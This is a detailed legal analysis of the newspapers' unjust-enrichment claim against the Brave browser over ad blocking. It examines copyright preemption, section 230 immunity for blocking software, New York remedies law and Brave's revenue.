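| Opera | Ads, if the user turns this on | Advertising and search deals | Yes, though the user's choice is clearer |
| Google Chrome | All ads on sites that keep showing very intrusive ones | Advertising | In principle |

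AdGuard is the difficult case for the newspapers because its customers pay to have ads blocked, which links its income to the blocking much more clearly than Brave's. If it is unjust to profit from removing a newspaper's ads, AdGuard's profits look more unjust than Brave's. The newspapers could reply that Brave's profits are unjust because Brave, unlike AdGuard, competes with them for advertisers, but then the claim begins to look like a complaint about competition, which is normally lawful.

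Chrome is a difficult case for anyone who thinks it is always wrong for a company to both block ads and sell them. Google sells more advertising than anyone else, and since 2018 its browser has removed ads from sites that repeatedly break an industry standard. A court could distinguish Chrome from Brave because Chrome blocks far fewer ads and gives sites a chance to fix the problem first. But the court would then have to judge how much blocking is reasonable, which is harder than determining whether a company also sells ads.

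Other browsers are adding to their blocking tools. *Vivaldi 8.3 blocks ads and trackers at three strengths* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Vivaldi lets users choose a level of blocking for each site and load any filter list from a web address. Vivaldi earns money mainly from deals with search engines and other partners. If payments from search engines count as advertising money, the promise to pursue only companies that sell ads would protect fewer browsers than it seems to.

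Ad blockers have some reason to worry, because the industry's past complaints have not always been limited to companies that sell ads. After the 2016 letter, the same trade association asked federal regulators to ban "ad substitution", according to EFF, a digital rights group. That request fits the narrow version of the claim. But the association also wanted regulators to stop ad-blocking companies from promoting subscriptions and small payments as alternatives to ads, and it objected to tools that get around metered paywalls. EFF warned that a rule against evading tracking over time would endanger every browser-based privacy tool. That warning wasn't about ad substitution, and the four newspapers aren't bound by what a trade association wanted ten years ago.

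If the newspapers won in Manhattan, the ruling wouldn't directly bind other judges, and New York's own courts could later decide that the federal judge misread state law. Other publishers could still copy the claim, and a small company might drop its ad blocker to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, unless the federal immunity for makers of blocking software covers this kind of case. A judge who wanted to help the newspapers without alarming everyone else could limit the ruling to ads that appear over a publisher's page. Such a ruling wouldn't cover Brave's new-tab images and search ads, which may account for most of the money.

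## Whether federal copyright law displaces the claim

Brave may be able to defeat the ad-revenue count without arguing about fairness. If the count is in substance a copyright claim, federal law preempts it, and a judge can dismiss it before anyone looks at Brave's accounts. All four newspapers have already lost claims against OpenAI and Microsoft on this ground, which is probably why they now insist that this count has nothing to do with copying.

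### The two questions in section 301

American authors used to have rights under federal copyright law and roughly equivalent rights under state law. In 1976, Congress replaced these with a single federal system, as the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* explains. Since January 1, 1978, Section 301 of the Copyright Act, in the U.S. Code (2018), has barred anyone from using state law to claim a right "equivalent" to copyright in the kinds of work that copyright covers.

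A judge asks two questions about a state-law claim:

1. Does it concern a type of work that copyright covers, such as an article, a photograph or a film?
2. Does it assert a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's own rights? These are the rights to copy a work, adapt it, distribute it, perform it and display it.

If both answers are yes, federal law preempts the claim. A plaintiff can avoid a yes to the second question by showing that the claim has an "extra element", something a copyright owner wouldn't have to prove and that makes the claim different in kind from an infringement claim. Suppose an employee promises to keep a manual secret and then gives a copy to a rival. Making the copy may infringe copyright, but the employer can also sue for breach of confidence, which copyright law doesn't cover.

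### Why making money is not an extra element

*Briarpatch Limited, L.P. v. Phoenix Pictures, Inc.* (reproduced on FindLaw) is the leading decision for New York. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court there, issued it in 2004. Gerard Rubin said he had put more than $6 million into the projects of a partnership that bought the film rights to the novel *The Thin Red Line*. The two men who controlled the partnership sold the rights to Phoenix Pictures and kept the proceeds. Phoenix finished the film, which earned a substantial profit. Rubin and the partnership sued Phoenix for unjust enrichment.

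The judges asked what Phoenix had done to enrich itself at the partnership's expense. Phoenix had turned a novel and a screenplay into a film without the partnership's permission, and copyright protects the right to adapt a work. Rubin also had to prove that Phoenix gained something, which a copyright owner doesn't have to prove. The judges thought this requirement narrowed the claim without changing its nature. If enrichment did count as an extra element, federal law could never preempt an unjust-enrichment claim, because every such claim requires it.

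Rubin also accused several defendants of helping the two men betray their duty to the partnership. The court held that this betrayal was an extra element, so federal law did not preempt the claim. Rubin also sued a company for unjust enrichment, alleging that the men had channelled the sale money through it. The court declined to decide whether federal law preempted that claim, because the answer depended on how the plaintiffs developed their theory.

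*Briarpatch* therefore doesn't rule out every unjust-enrichment claim connected to a copyrighted work. The newspapers will want to present the ad-revenue count as a dispute over diverted money, while Brave will want to liken it to the claim about the film.

### News, song lyrics and lost web traffic

The Second Circuit took a similarly strict view of a claim about news in Sack (2011), *Barclays Capital Inc. v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc.* Three investment firms sent clients recommendations to buy or sell shares, and a financial news service published the recommendations to its own subscribers. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Barclays Capital Inc., et al. v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc.* (2011), the trial court found that the service infringed the copyright in the firms' reports 17 times. It also found the service liable for "hot news" misappropriation, a state-law claim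 against rivals who take time-sensitive news.

The appeals court reversed the hot-news ruling. It accepted that some hot-news claims survive preemption, but only if the defendant sells the plaintiff's news as if the defendant had gathered it. But the news service had told its readers which firm made each recommendation. The Times joined a friend-of-the-court brief in the case.

The newspapers couldn't easily use the hot-news exception for the ad-blocking claim, because blocking an ad doesn't involve passing off anybody's news. The 1918 Supreme Court case behind the exception did condemn interference with a news business "precisely at the point where the profit is to be reaped". That phrase fits an ad blocker, which acts in the second or so when a newspaper would earn its money.

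A later case about song lyrics, *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022), is more useful for judging the ad-revenue count. Genius, a website where fans transcribe songs, accused LyricFind of copying the transcriptions and licensing them to Google. Genius said it lost visitors because Google showed the transcriptions in search results. The trial judge dismissed the whole complaint, including an unjust-enrichment claim. Genius dropped that claim on appeal, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against it on the rest. The appeals court's decision is not binding precedent, but it applies several rules that are binding.

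Genius argued that it was protecting its investment of time and labour, not the lyrics themselves. The judges pointed out that Genius had repeatedly accused the two companies in its complaint of taking "content". They looked for the "gravamen", or central wrong, of each claim and found that it was unauthorised publication. Genius's loss of web traffic, and presumably of the ad income that came with it, didn't change that. The newspapers' claim could be displaced for the same reason if they disclaim copying but also complain that Brave profits from their journalism.

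Genius also argued that its transcriptions weren't original enough for copyright to protect them. That argument also failed, because section 301 can preempt a state claim even where copyright gives the plaintiff no protection. Brave could therefore argue, without contradicting itself, that ad blocking doesn't infringe copyright and that federal law still preempts the claim.

Deception can sometimes save a claim from displacement by federal copyright law. Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Out Genius' Laughable Lawsuit Against Google Over Licensed Lyric Copying* recounts that Genius cited a case in which deception saved an unjust-enrichment claim, but the trial judge found that case too different. On appeal, Genius said the companies had tried to hide their copying, and the judges answered that hiding it afterwards is different from obtaining the lyrics by deceit. If Brave's filter lists hide its ad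 blocking from the newspapers' detection scripts, the newspapers could try a better version of this argument, because the concealment would happen during the visit and help the blocking succeed.

Genius had filed its case in a New York state court, and the defendants moved it to federal court. Under *Briarpatch*, defendants can do this when copyright law preempts a claim, and the federal court must then dismiss the claim. So if a federal judge declined to hear the ad-revenue count and the newspapers refiled it in state court, they wouldn't necessarily avoid preemption.

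### Recent rulings in suits against AI companies

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), where the newspapers have now sued Brave, dismissed their misappropriation claims against OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2025. The three smaller papers were in the group Rijo calls the "Daily News plaintiffs" in that case. The newspapers had alleged that chatbots used their work to compete with them, costing them advertising and subscription income. The judge held that federal law preempted the claims and, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), dismissed them "with prejudice", which means the newspapers can't bring them again.

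One part of that case closely resembles ad blocking. Wirecutter, the Times's product review site, earns a commission when readers buy something through its links. The Times complained that the chatbots repeated Wirecutter's recommendations with the links removed. The judge accepted that this might well harm the Times and benefit the AI companies, but still held that copyright law governed the claim.

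Brave will probably cite this ruling, since its browser also removes the part of a page that earns money. However, the chatbots had to reproduce Wirecutter's recommendations before they could leave out the links. In Brave's browser, the Times's own server supplies the article, and the reader is entitled to see it.

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025) addressed an unjust enrichment claim. The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag and earns much of its income from advertising, said OpenAI had enriched itself by training its models on Ziff Davis's articles without paying. To avoid preemption, it described the wrong as "use" of the articles instead of "reproduction". Judge Stein didn't think the wording made a difference and dismissed the claim, describing the earlier rulings as uniform.

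In July 2026, another Manhattan judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed an unjust-enrichment claim that Reddit had brought against the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi (MLex, 2026). Reddit said the companies had evaded a system that Google uses to keep automated programs out of its search results. That accusation was enough for a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), it didn't make the unjust-enrichment claim different in kind from a copyright claim, because the claim was still mainly about copying Reddit's content. The only state-law claim to survive was for conspiracy, because it concerned an agreement to evade the system.

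A federal judge in California had reached the opposite result on March 30, 2026, in Reddit's case against Anthropic. She found that Reddit's unjust-enrichment claim was about more than profiting from copyrighted content without paying, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) attributes that finding to Reddit's allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. The judge sent the case back to state court, where the companies argued about preemption again in August (Daily Journal, 2026, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*).

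The newspapers can cite the California ruling, but a Manhattan judge is more likely to follow the New York rulings. The California case also involved safeguards on Reddit's side that Anthropic had allegedly bypassed. A browser that doesn't download an ad hasn't bypassed a safeguard, because an ad doesn't restrict access to the site.

### Two ways to describe what Brave did

The newspapers could describe the same conduct as an article claim ("Brave used our articles to sell its ads") or as a blocking claim ("Brave blocked our ads and sold its own").

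Federal law would almost certainly preempt the article claim. Articles are plainly the kind of work copyright covers. The newspapers allege that Brave used them for profit without permission, and Judge Stein rejected that theory when Ziff Davis tried it. Adding that Brave's profit came from advertising wouldn't help the newspapers, because under *Briarpatch* the profit doesn't change the nature of the claim.

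The blocking claim is safer because the browser blocks an ad by not requesting it from the advertising company's server. A copyright owner can stop other people from copying or displaying a work, but has no right to make them display it. A cinema doesn't infringe the copyright in advertisements by leaving them out before a film, and Brave doesn't infringe the copyright in an ad by not showing it. The right the newspapers assert therefore doesn't look like any of the rights in copyright law.

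Brave's best answer is that the newspapers want to control how their pages look. A page without its ads is an altered version of the page, and copyright law covers both adapting a work and displaying it. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Best Carpet Values v. Google*, which concerned ads Google had placed over other companies' pages. It held that how a website appears on a screen is a matter for copyright law.

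The newspapers could reply with the example of a hypothetical browser that displays every ad but blocks the signal telling the advertiser that the ad appeared. The page would look exactly as the newspaper intended, but the newspaper still wouldn't get paid. If the newspaper would make the same complaint about this browser as about one that blocks ads, its complaint is about money, not the page's appearance. This reply seems good enough to persuade a judge in Manhattan, but it would be less likely to succeed in San Francisco.

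The newspapers' disclaimer looks designed for this dispute, but as Rijo quotes it, it covers only "copying, reproduction, or distribution". It omits the rights of adaptation, performance and display, which are also part of copyright law. Brave is most likely to raise adaptation and display.

A disclaimer can't by itself decide whether copyright law displaces the claim. Genius and Ziff Davis each told the court that they were protecting something other than a copyright, and in both cases the judges decided for themselves what the claim was about. The disclaimer will help only if the facts that the newspapers allege in support of the count are also about ads. For example, if they argue that their journalism makes Brave's notifications more valuable, it becomes easier to trace Brave's gain to the newspapers, but the blocking claim becomes more like the article claim.

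### What Brave took, if not the articles

Because the newspapers have given up the articles as a basis for the claim, they must identify something else they say Brave took from them. The articles would have been the most obvious answer, since journalism is what the newspapers produce and why people visit their sites.

| What Brave allegedly took | Would federal law preempt the claim? | What other problem would the newspapers have? |
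|---|---|---|
| The articles | Almost certainly | They have said the count doesn't depend on copying them |
| The ad spaces on their pages | Possibly, because the claim concerns the page's appearance | Brave apparently leaves the spaces empty |
| The money advertisers would have paid them | Probably not | The advertisers usually kept it or spent it elsewhere |
| Their readers' attention | Probably not | It belongs to the readers |

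The advertisers' money is probably the newspapers' best choice, because they can describe that loss without mentioning any article. But an advertiser owes nothing for an ad that never appeared, so the newspapers lost only the chance to earn the money. It is difficult to say that Brave now has that chance, since it can't sell the space on their pages. The newspapers would still need to show that Brave's own ad income came at their expense.

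The newspapers could argue that Brave took the benefit of each visit. They pay to attract the reader, and Brave keeps her as a user while cutting off the ad revenue they expected in return. This argument is closer to what seems unfair about Brave's business. But a judge may point out that the newspapers attracted the reader by publishing an article she wanted to read, which could bring the claim back to copyright.

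That doesn't necessarily defeat the claim. A museum could complain that someone had nailed its donation box shut without accusing anyone of copying its paintings, even though visitors come for the paintings. Similarly, the newspapers can mention their journalism to explain why people visit, as long as the wrong they allege is the blocking. The distinction is narrow, and they would have to maintain it throughout the case. A court would probably hold them to the disclaimer unless they amended their complaints.

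However, the museum has an advantage over the newspapers. It owns the box, so it can sue for the damage and does not need to claim unjust enrichment.

### New York's rule against duplicate claims

Even if the count survives federal preemption, New York law doesn't allow an unjust enrichment claim that merely "duplicates, or replaces" an ordinary contract or tort claim. Judge Smith (2012) stated this rule in *Corsello v Verizon N.Y., Inc.*, a case about Verizon's boxes on apartment buildings. Unjust enrichment would add nothing if the building owners won on their other claims, and it couldn't help them if they lost.

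New York courts still apply the rule that unjust enrichment is not a catch-all claim. In a 2023 ruling summarised by the New York Appellate Digest, an appeals court repeated the rule and rejected a claim because a contract already covered the issue. Defendants in AI cases use the rule as a fallback argument. In its motion to dismiss Reddit's claims, Perplexity (2026) argued that copyright law preempted the unjust-enrichment claim and that, even if it didn't, the claim was duplicative. Brave could easily make the same arguments.

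Both rules would work against an article claim because it would repeat the newspapers' three copyright counts, while a blocking claim repeats none of their other counts. The disclaimer therefore also helps the newspapers if they lose on copyright, because the ad-revenue count need not look like a second attempt to get the same money.

The word "replaces" is a bigger threat to the newspapers. Brave can argue that New York already has torts for this kind of harm and that the newspapers didn't plead them because they would lose. One is interference with a contract, which requires a breach. An advertiser that pays per showing doesn't breach its contract by paying nothing for an ad that never appeared. Another is interference with business relations that fall short of a contract. Under the Court of Appeals' decision in *Carvel v. Noonan* (2004), the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant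 committed a crime or a separate tort. It isn't clear that blocking an ad is either.

The newspapers would answer that *Corsello* reserves unjust enrichment for cases where the defendant has committed no recognised tort, so the lack of a tort can't by itself defeat the claim. That argument is fair, but it is stronger when no tort covers the subject at all. New York tort law already covers businesses that disrupt each other's dealings with customers, and by design it imposes no liability for much of that conduct. A judge may be reluctant to let the newspapers use unjust enrichment to recover Brave's profits from conduct that tort law allows.

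## Whether federal law protects makers of blocking software

Brave may have a second defence under federal law. Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act protects companies that give people tools for blocking online material. It is less well known than the part of section 230 that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. If it covers the ad-revenue count, the newspapers will lose that count even if they prove every element of unjust enrichment.

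### What the law covers

In 1995, a New York trial court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for its users' posts because it had chosen to filter some of them. Members of Congress worried that companies would stop filtering or stop making software that let parents block pornography. Congress passed section 230 the next year, partly in response.

According to the law's official text on GovInfo, the federal government's publications site, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" can be "held liable on account of" two kinds of action. Subparagraph A covers restricting access in good faith to material that the provider or user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", as when a video site takes down a video. Subparagraph B covers giving others "the technical means to restrict access" to such material.

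Brave would probably rely on subparagraph B, because it supplies the software and the blocking happens in the reader's browser.

### The adware company that sued Kaspersky

The most useful precedent for Brave is the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango offered free videos, games and music to people who installed one of its programs and agreed to see ads while they browsed. Kaspersky's security software classified those programs as adware. Zango said Kaspersky's software disabled Zango's toolbar of advertisers' links, showed Zango's users warnings until they gave up, and prevented new installations.

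Zango sued Kaspersky Lab for interference with its contracts and several other wrongs, including unjust enrichment. In *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2007), the federal trial court in the Western District of Washington dismissed the whole case under section 230, and the appeals court agreed.

Like the newspapers, Zango gave people content, paid for it with ads, and complained when another company's software interfered. Brave can point out that section 230 defeated all of Zango's claims, including unjust enrichment. But the appeals court didn't discuss that claim separately and said only that section 230 covers business torts. The case was also about Kaspersky blocking programs that people install on their computers, which can do more harm than a banner on a news site, and not about any advertising that Kaspersky sold.

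### Whether a browser meets the conditions

The definition of an "interactive computer service" includes makers of filtering software if they give multiple users access to a server. Kaspersky qualified because its customers' software fetched updates from its servers. Brave's browser fetches new versions of its filter lists in much the same way. Judge Raymond Fisher, writing separately in *Zango*, thought browser makers would seem to qualify because most browsers can filter content.

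Shields is plainly a technical means of restricting access, but the newspapers could argue that Brave does the restricting itself, rather than giving users the means to do it, because it picks the lists and turns them on by default. Zango similarly argued that Kaspersky overrode its customers' wishes. The Ninth Circuit thought this made no difference, because the customers had chosen to install and use the software and could switch to another product if they disliked it. Brave's position is better than Kaspersky's was, because its users can turn Shields off for any site. But people who buy security software want it to block things, while some of Brave's users may have chosen the browser for its speed or tokens.

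The condition that the blocked material be objectionable is harder to judge. Zango waited too long to argue on appeal that its programs weren't objectionable, so the court never decided the point. In a later case, the same court suggested that spam, malware and adware could all count, but an ordinary department store ad on the Times's website is none of these.

The test under the statute is whether the provider or the user considers the material objectionable, not whether a judge would. Brave can say that it objects to ads that track people. The newspapers will reply that a company that sells ads can hardly find them objectionable. Brave's default settings support its argument because they let through most ads that come from the site itself. That fits an objection to tracking by outside companies better than an objection to advertising.

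Subparagraph A requires good faith, but subparagraph B doesn't mention it. The court noticed the difference in *Zango*, but didn't decide whether B contains an unwritten good-faith condition, because Zango had also raised that argument too late. Fisher agreed with the result but was uneasy about it. He imagined a browser whose maker secretly filtered search results to hide its critics and favour itself over its competitors. Users wouldn't know to switch to another browser. He doubted that Congress had meant to protect a company that did this.

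Brave sells ads, and its browser blocks other companies' ads, so it has something in common with Fisher's example. But Brave advertises the blocking rather than hiding it from its users.

### When the two companies compete

Ten years later, a case between two security software makers led to a limit on the law that addressed Fisher's worry. Malwarebytes and Enigma had competed since 2008, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products as a threat. In late 2016, Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users didn't seem to like. Its software immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products, SpyHunter and RegHunter. Enigma said that Malwarebytes was using the new definition as a pretext to take its customers.

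In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.*, the trial judge read *Zango* as letting Malwarebytes block whatever it considered objectionable, and dismissed the case. In 2019, a Ninth Circuit panel disagreed by two to one, holding that software isn't "otherwise objectionable" if the company blocking it objects for anticompetitive reasons.

The majority relied on the goals Congress wrote into section 230, which include preserving a competitive market and giving users more control over what they see. It reasoned that people who buy a filter trust it to block what they want blocked, and wouldn't expect it to hide useful programs to hurt a rival. Malwarebytes said its reasons were legitimate because Enigma's products scared people into downloading them. The judges didn't decide who was right, because Enigma's specific allegation of an anticompetitive motive was enough to survive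 a motion to dismiss.

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She found nothing in the statute that treats competitors differently, and thought the majority's real objection was that Congress had written the law too broadly. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2020, Justice Clarence Thomas criticised courts for relying on "nontextual arguments" about section 230, Courthouse News reported. He mainly worried that courts had made the protection too broad, but the majority's appeal to the law's purposes is open to a similar criticism.

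The newspapers would like a judge to treat Brave like Malwarebytes. Brave competes with them for advertisers' money and blocks the ads they sell. They could cite the 2016 plan as evidence of motive, because Brave then meant to sell the ad space left empty by its blocking.

Brave has several answers:

- Malwarebytes and Enigma sold the same kind of product. Brave doesn't publish a newspaper, and the newspapers don't make a browser.
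- Malwarebytes wrote its own definition and changed it shortly before it flagged Enigma. Brave takes most of its rules from lists that outsiders maintain and applies them across the web.
- Brave's default settings let Google's search ads through, although those compete with Brave's own search ads more directly than a newspaper's banners do.
- Brave's users expect it to block ads, so the blocking doesn't betray their trust.

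These are good answers, but most of them depend on facts. If the newspapers have alleged an anticompetitive motive in enough detail, a judge who follows *Enigma* may have to accept the allegation for now and let them look for evidence. Press accounts don't make clear whether they have. But such an allegation would also make the count look more like an unfair-competition claim, and Brave could say that the newspapers should have pleaded one.

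### What courts in New York have said

The Ninth Circuit covers California, Washington and other western states, so neither decision will bind the judge unless the newspapers' cases move to San Francisco. Enigma had sued in the same Manhattan court as the newspapers, partly under New York law. The judge transferred the case to California because Malwarebytes had its headquarters there and its conduct affected people across the country. Brave could cite that transfer if it asks for one.

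No New York court appears to have decided whether subparagraph B protects an ad blocker. The closest rulings concern subparagraph A, and the most important of them, a March 2021 Second Circuit decision in favor of the video site Vimeo, is no longer precedent. Vimeo had closed the account of a man who posted videos promoting efforts to change people's sexual orientation. The judges gave Vimeo wide discretion and distinguished *Enigma*, according to *Important Second Circuit Opinion Says Section 230(c)(2)(A) Protects Online Account Terminations*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog.

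In July, the judges replaced that opinion with a more cautious one. Vimeo still won, but they noted concerns that section 230 could protect anticompetitive conduct. They added that "certain claims sounding in contract or tort" might fall outside subsection (c)(2), according to *Second Circuit Rejects an Account Termination Lawsuit…Again (Phew!)* on Eric Goldman's blog. In September, they withdrew the July opinion too, and then ruled for Vimeo on other grounds. The newspapers can quote the July opinion as a sign of what some judges in New York think, but it has no legal force.

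The New York Appellate Division, a state appeals court, went further in Vimeo's favour the next year in *Word of God Fellowship, Inc. v Vimeo, Inc.* (2022). The religious broadcaster Daystar had sued for breach of contract and unjust enrichment after Vimeo removed five videos linking childhood vaccines to autism. The court held that section 230 barred both claims. It followed *Enigma* in reading "otherwise objectionable" broadly, and said that the provider decides what is objectionable.

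The decision helps Brave because the court treated an order to return an unjust gain as liability that section 230 can prevent. However, the court gave a second reason for rejecting the unjust-enrichment claim, that a contract already covered the dispute. It also contrasted the case with *Enigma* because Daystar hadn't alleged that Vimeo's stated reason was a pretext. The newspapers could cite that passage if they allege that Brave's stated reason is a pretext. A federal judge doesn't have to follow a state court on a question of federal law, but may well find the decision persuasive.

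### Whether the count is about blocking or selling

The newspapers' simplest answer to section 230 is that they are suing for the money Brave made from selling ads, not over its blocking. Selling an ad doesn't give anyone the means to restrict access to anything. Brave could hand over the money and go on blocking as before.

Brave would say that only the blocking connects its ad income to the newspapers, so any liability would be "on account of" the blocking.

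Suppose Brave earns $10 million from ads in a year, and would have earned $6 million if it had blocked nothing and attracted fewer users. The newspapers can't easily claim the $6 million, because Brave would have made it anyway. Their best claim is to some part of the other $4 million. But Brave earned that money by offering a blocking tool, so making Brave pay it over looks very much like holding it liable for offering the tool. The better the newspapers prove that Brave gained at their expense, the more their claim appears to rest on conduct that section 230 protects.

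The newspapers could reply that the law protects supplying a tool, but not every business its maker builds around it. If a security company's software removed a rival's toolbar and then installed the company's own without asking, section 230 might cover the removal but wouldn't cover the installation. That reply works when the second act is wrong in itself, but there is nothing wrong in itself with selling an ad on Brave's own new-tab page.

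In-page replacement would be easier to separate from the blocking, because putting an ad into a newspaper's page doesn't restrict access to anything. The newspapers could challenge the insertion without challenging the blocking. They could try the same with notifications that pop up over an article, but notifications don't depend on the blocking, so the newspapers would need another explanation of what Brave took from them.

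If the alleged wrong is the combination of blocking and selling, Brave has the better argument from the statute's wording. The newspapers would probably do better to accept that the count is partly about blocking and use the ad sales to show why Brave blocks. Under *Enigma*, a bad enough motive would remove the protection. The newspapers would need to persuade a Manhattan judge to follow *Enigma* despite Rawlinson's dissent, or argue the point in San Francisco, where *Enigma* is already the law.

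Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit applies it only to claims involving established federal rights, such as copyright, so Brave can't use section 230 against the three copyright counts. But the newspapers say the ad-revenue count doesn't depend on copying, which makes it hard for them to use the exception if Brave raises section 230 against that count. If the count is really about copyright, federal law probably preempts it.

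### Recent changes, and Brave's silence so far

The main recent change came on August 10, 2026, when the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta*, part of the litigation over social media addiction, that section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give a company immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A company that raises section 230 and loses therefore can't appeal at once. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warned that companies without Meta's money would have to pay for long cases that section 230 should ultimately defeat.

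The ruling doesn't change what subparagraph B covers, and a trial judge can still dismiss a claim under section 230. But if Brave raised the defence in San Francisco and the judge rejected it, Brave might have to go through a trial before it could appeal. It might face the same wait in New York, because federal courts don't usually allow an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Brave could probably afford a trial more easily than the maker of a small ad blocker.

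In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) argued in August that Congress had discussed reforming or repealing section 230, but it was the courts that had steadily weakened it. He didn't describe any new legislation.

Brave doesn't appear to have invoked section 230 publicly, either in its 2016 dispute with the newspapers or since they sued. It could still raise the defence in a motion to dismiss if the newspapers' own complaints show that the protection applies. The complaints describe a browser that blocks ads, which helps Brave, but they also describe a company that sells its own ads, so a judge may want to know more about Brave's motives before deciding.

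## How much money could be at stake

Even if the newspapers won the ad-revenue count, they might not get much for it. The amount depends on which of these a court decided to measure:

- all the money Brave earns from ads
- the part of that money that Brave earns from the newspapers' own readers
- the ad income the newspapers lost because Brave blocked their ads

According to Rijo, the newspapers want the ad revenue that Brave earned while blocking their ads. Brave blocks ads by default on nearly every site, so this could mean almost everything it earns from advertising. But most of that money has no obvious connection to these four newspapers. A share based on the newspapers' own readers would be easier to justify, though harder to calculate. The newspapers' lost ad income may be simpler to estimate, because they know what their ads sell for, but they have asked for what Brave earned instead.

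### What New York law lets the newspapers recover

The main precedent is a trade-secret case between two makers of plastic security seals. TydenBrooks, the largest maker of one type of these seals, said former employees had taken its confidential manufacturing process to a rival, Cambridge Security Seals. A federal jury found Cambridge liable for misappropriating trade secrets, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. TydenBrooks sought the money Cambridge had saved by not developing its own process, rather than compensation for lost sales. An expert put those savings at a minimum of between $6.1 million and $12.2 million. The jury awarded $1.3 million on each of the three claims.

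The federal appeals court wasn't sure that New York law allowed this, so it asked the state's highest court. That court said no for all three claims, as Judge Feinman (2018) explained in *E.J. Brooks Co. v Cambridge Sec. Seals*. Compensatory damages should put the plaintiff back where it would have been without the wrong, but "do no more". A defendant's gain can serve as evidence of the plaintiff's loss only if the plaintiff shows that the two roughly correspond. The vote was four to three, according to Orrick's *New York Court Takes Saved Cost Damages off the Table* (2018). The federal appeals court then threw out the damages award and sent the case back to the trial court (Second Circuit, *E.J. Brooks Co. v. Cambridge Sec. Seals*).

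Feinman relied on two older cases that favor Brave. In *Michel Cosmetics v. Tsirkas* (1940), the defendants had stolen a rival's process for making lipsticks and sold the lipsticks in the same containers. The trial court awarded the rival all of the defendants' profits. The Court of Appeals found this excessive, partly because the defendants had sold lipsticks in countries where the rival wasn't marketing its own. Brave likewise earns money from people around the world who may never read the Orlando Sentinel.

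In *Hyde Park v. Lerner* (1985), a business had wrongfully solicited a rival's customers. The Court of Appeals held that the business was entitled to show that some of those customers had already stopped buying from the rival. Brave could similarly try to exclude from the damages any readers who would have blocked the newspapers' ads in any browser.

*IDT Corp. v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), which Feinman also discusses, is an even bigger problem for the newspapers. IDT had a contract with Telefonica that would have given it a 10% stake in the operations of an undersea cable. It accused its former adviser, Morgan Stanley, of using its confidential information to persuade Telefonica to break the contract, so that the bank could earn fees from finding a replacement for IDT. The Court of Appeals refused to make the bank hand over the fees "because IDT did not pay" them. As Feinman explained, IDT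 may have suffered harm, but it had no existing right to that money.

Brave's advertisers are in much the same position as Telefonica. They paid Brave, and the newspapers had no right to those payments. If the judge follows *IDT*, the newspapers may recover none of Brave's revenue from new-tab images or notifications, even if they can trace it precisely.

The newspapers' best answer is probably that they aren't asking for compensatory damages. Judge Wilson, who dissented in *E.J. Brooks*, argued that New York courts can order disgorgement, which takes away a wrongdoer's gains, as an equitable remedy, the kind courts developed for cases where ordinary damages wouldn't be fair. He accused the majority of giving a "half-answer" by ignoring this. The newspapers can argue that the decision therefore left equitable disgorgement available. But *IDT* was also about disgorgement, and an article on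 the legal site JD Supra concludes that a plaintiff claiming unjust enrichment can't recover more than its own losses.

The newspapers should also avoid TydenBrooks's mistake. It persuaded the trial judge to exclude evidence about why it had lost customers, because it considered its own losses irrelevant. If the newspapers present evidence of their losses from blocking, they can offer Brave's gain as a rough measure of those losses. They would need reasonable certainty, not exact figures.

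The newspapers therefore almost certainly can't recover all of Brave's ad revenue. They might recover the share connected to their readers if they can distinguish their case from *IDT*. They could also ask for their lost ad income, since Feinman treats the plaintiff's loss as the proper measure of compensation. But Brave would object that it never received that money and so can't give it back.

### What Brave earns from ads

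Brave is a private company, and the public figures for its revenue are rough. News Corp says in its court filing that Brave earned an estimated $20 million from ads and the Basic Attention Token in 2022, and $26 million in 2023. It cites Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors.

Sacra describes the $20 million as Brave's revenue, without limiting it to ads and the token. It lists 30% growth for 2023, which would bring revenue to $26 million. Sacra does not guarantee that its information is accurate. If its figures cover the whole company, they also include subscriptions and payments from other search engines, so Brave's ad revenue would have been lower.

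Brave's more recent revenue is better sourced. Its chief business officer, Brian Brown, told the technology news site The Information that annualized revenue had passed $100 million in the first quarter of 2025. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Brave was earning a little over $8.3 million a month. This doesn't show that it earned $100 million over a full year.

The three smaller papers say that Brave made more than $100 million by copying and reselling publishers' work, but that figure isn't a measure of ad revenue. News Corp also attributes Brave's growth since 2023 to selling content to AI companies. If they are right, much of the money came from the API rather than ads. The newspapers can use the figure to argue that copying was profitable, but they can't count the same API sales as advertising.

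The Information, which has the best available breakdown, reports that most of Brave's revenue comes from search, including search ads and the API. New-tab images, notifications, subscriptions and everything else therefore brought in less than half, or under about $50 million a year at the early 2025 rate. The newspapers would have more trouble claiming search-ad revenue, some of which Brave earns from people using other browsers.

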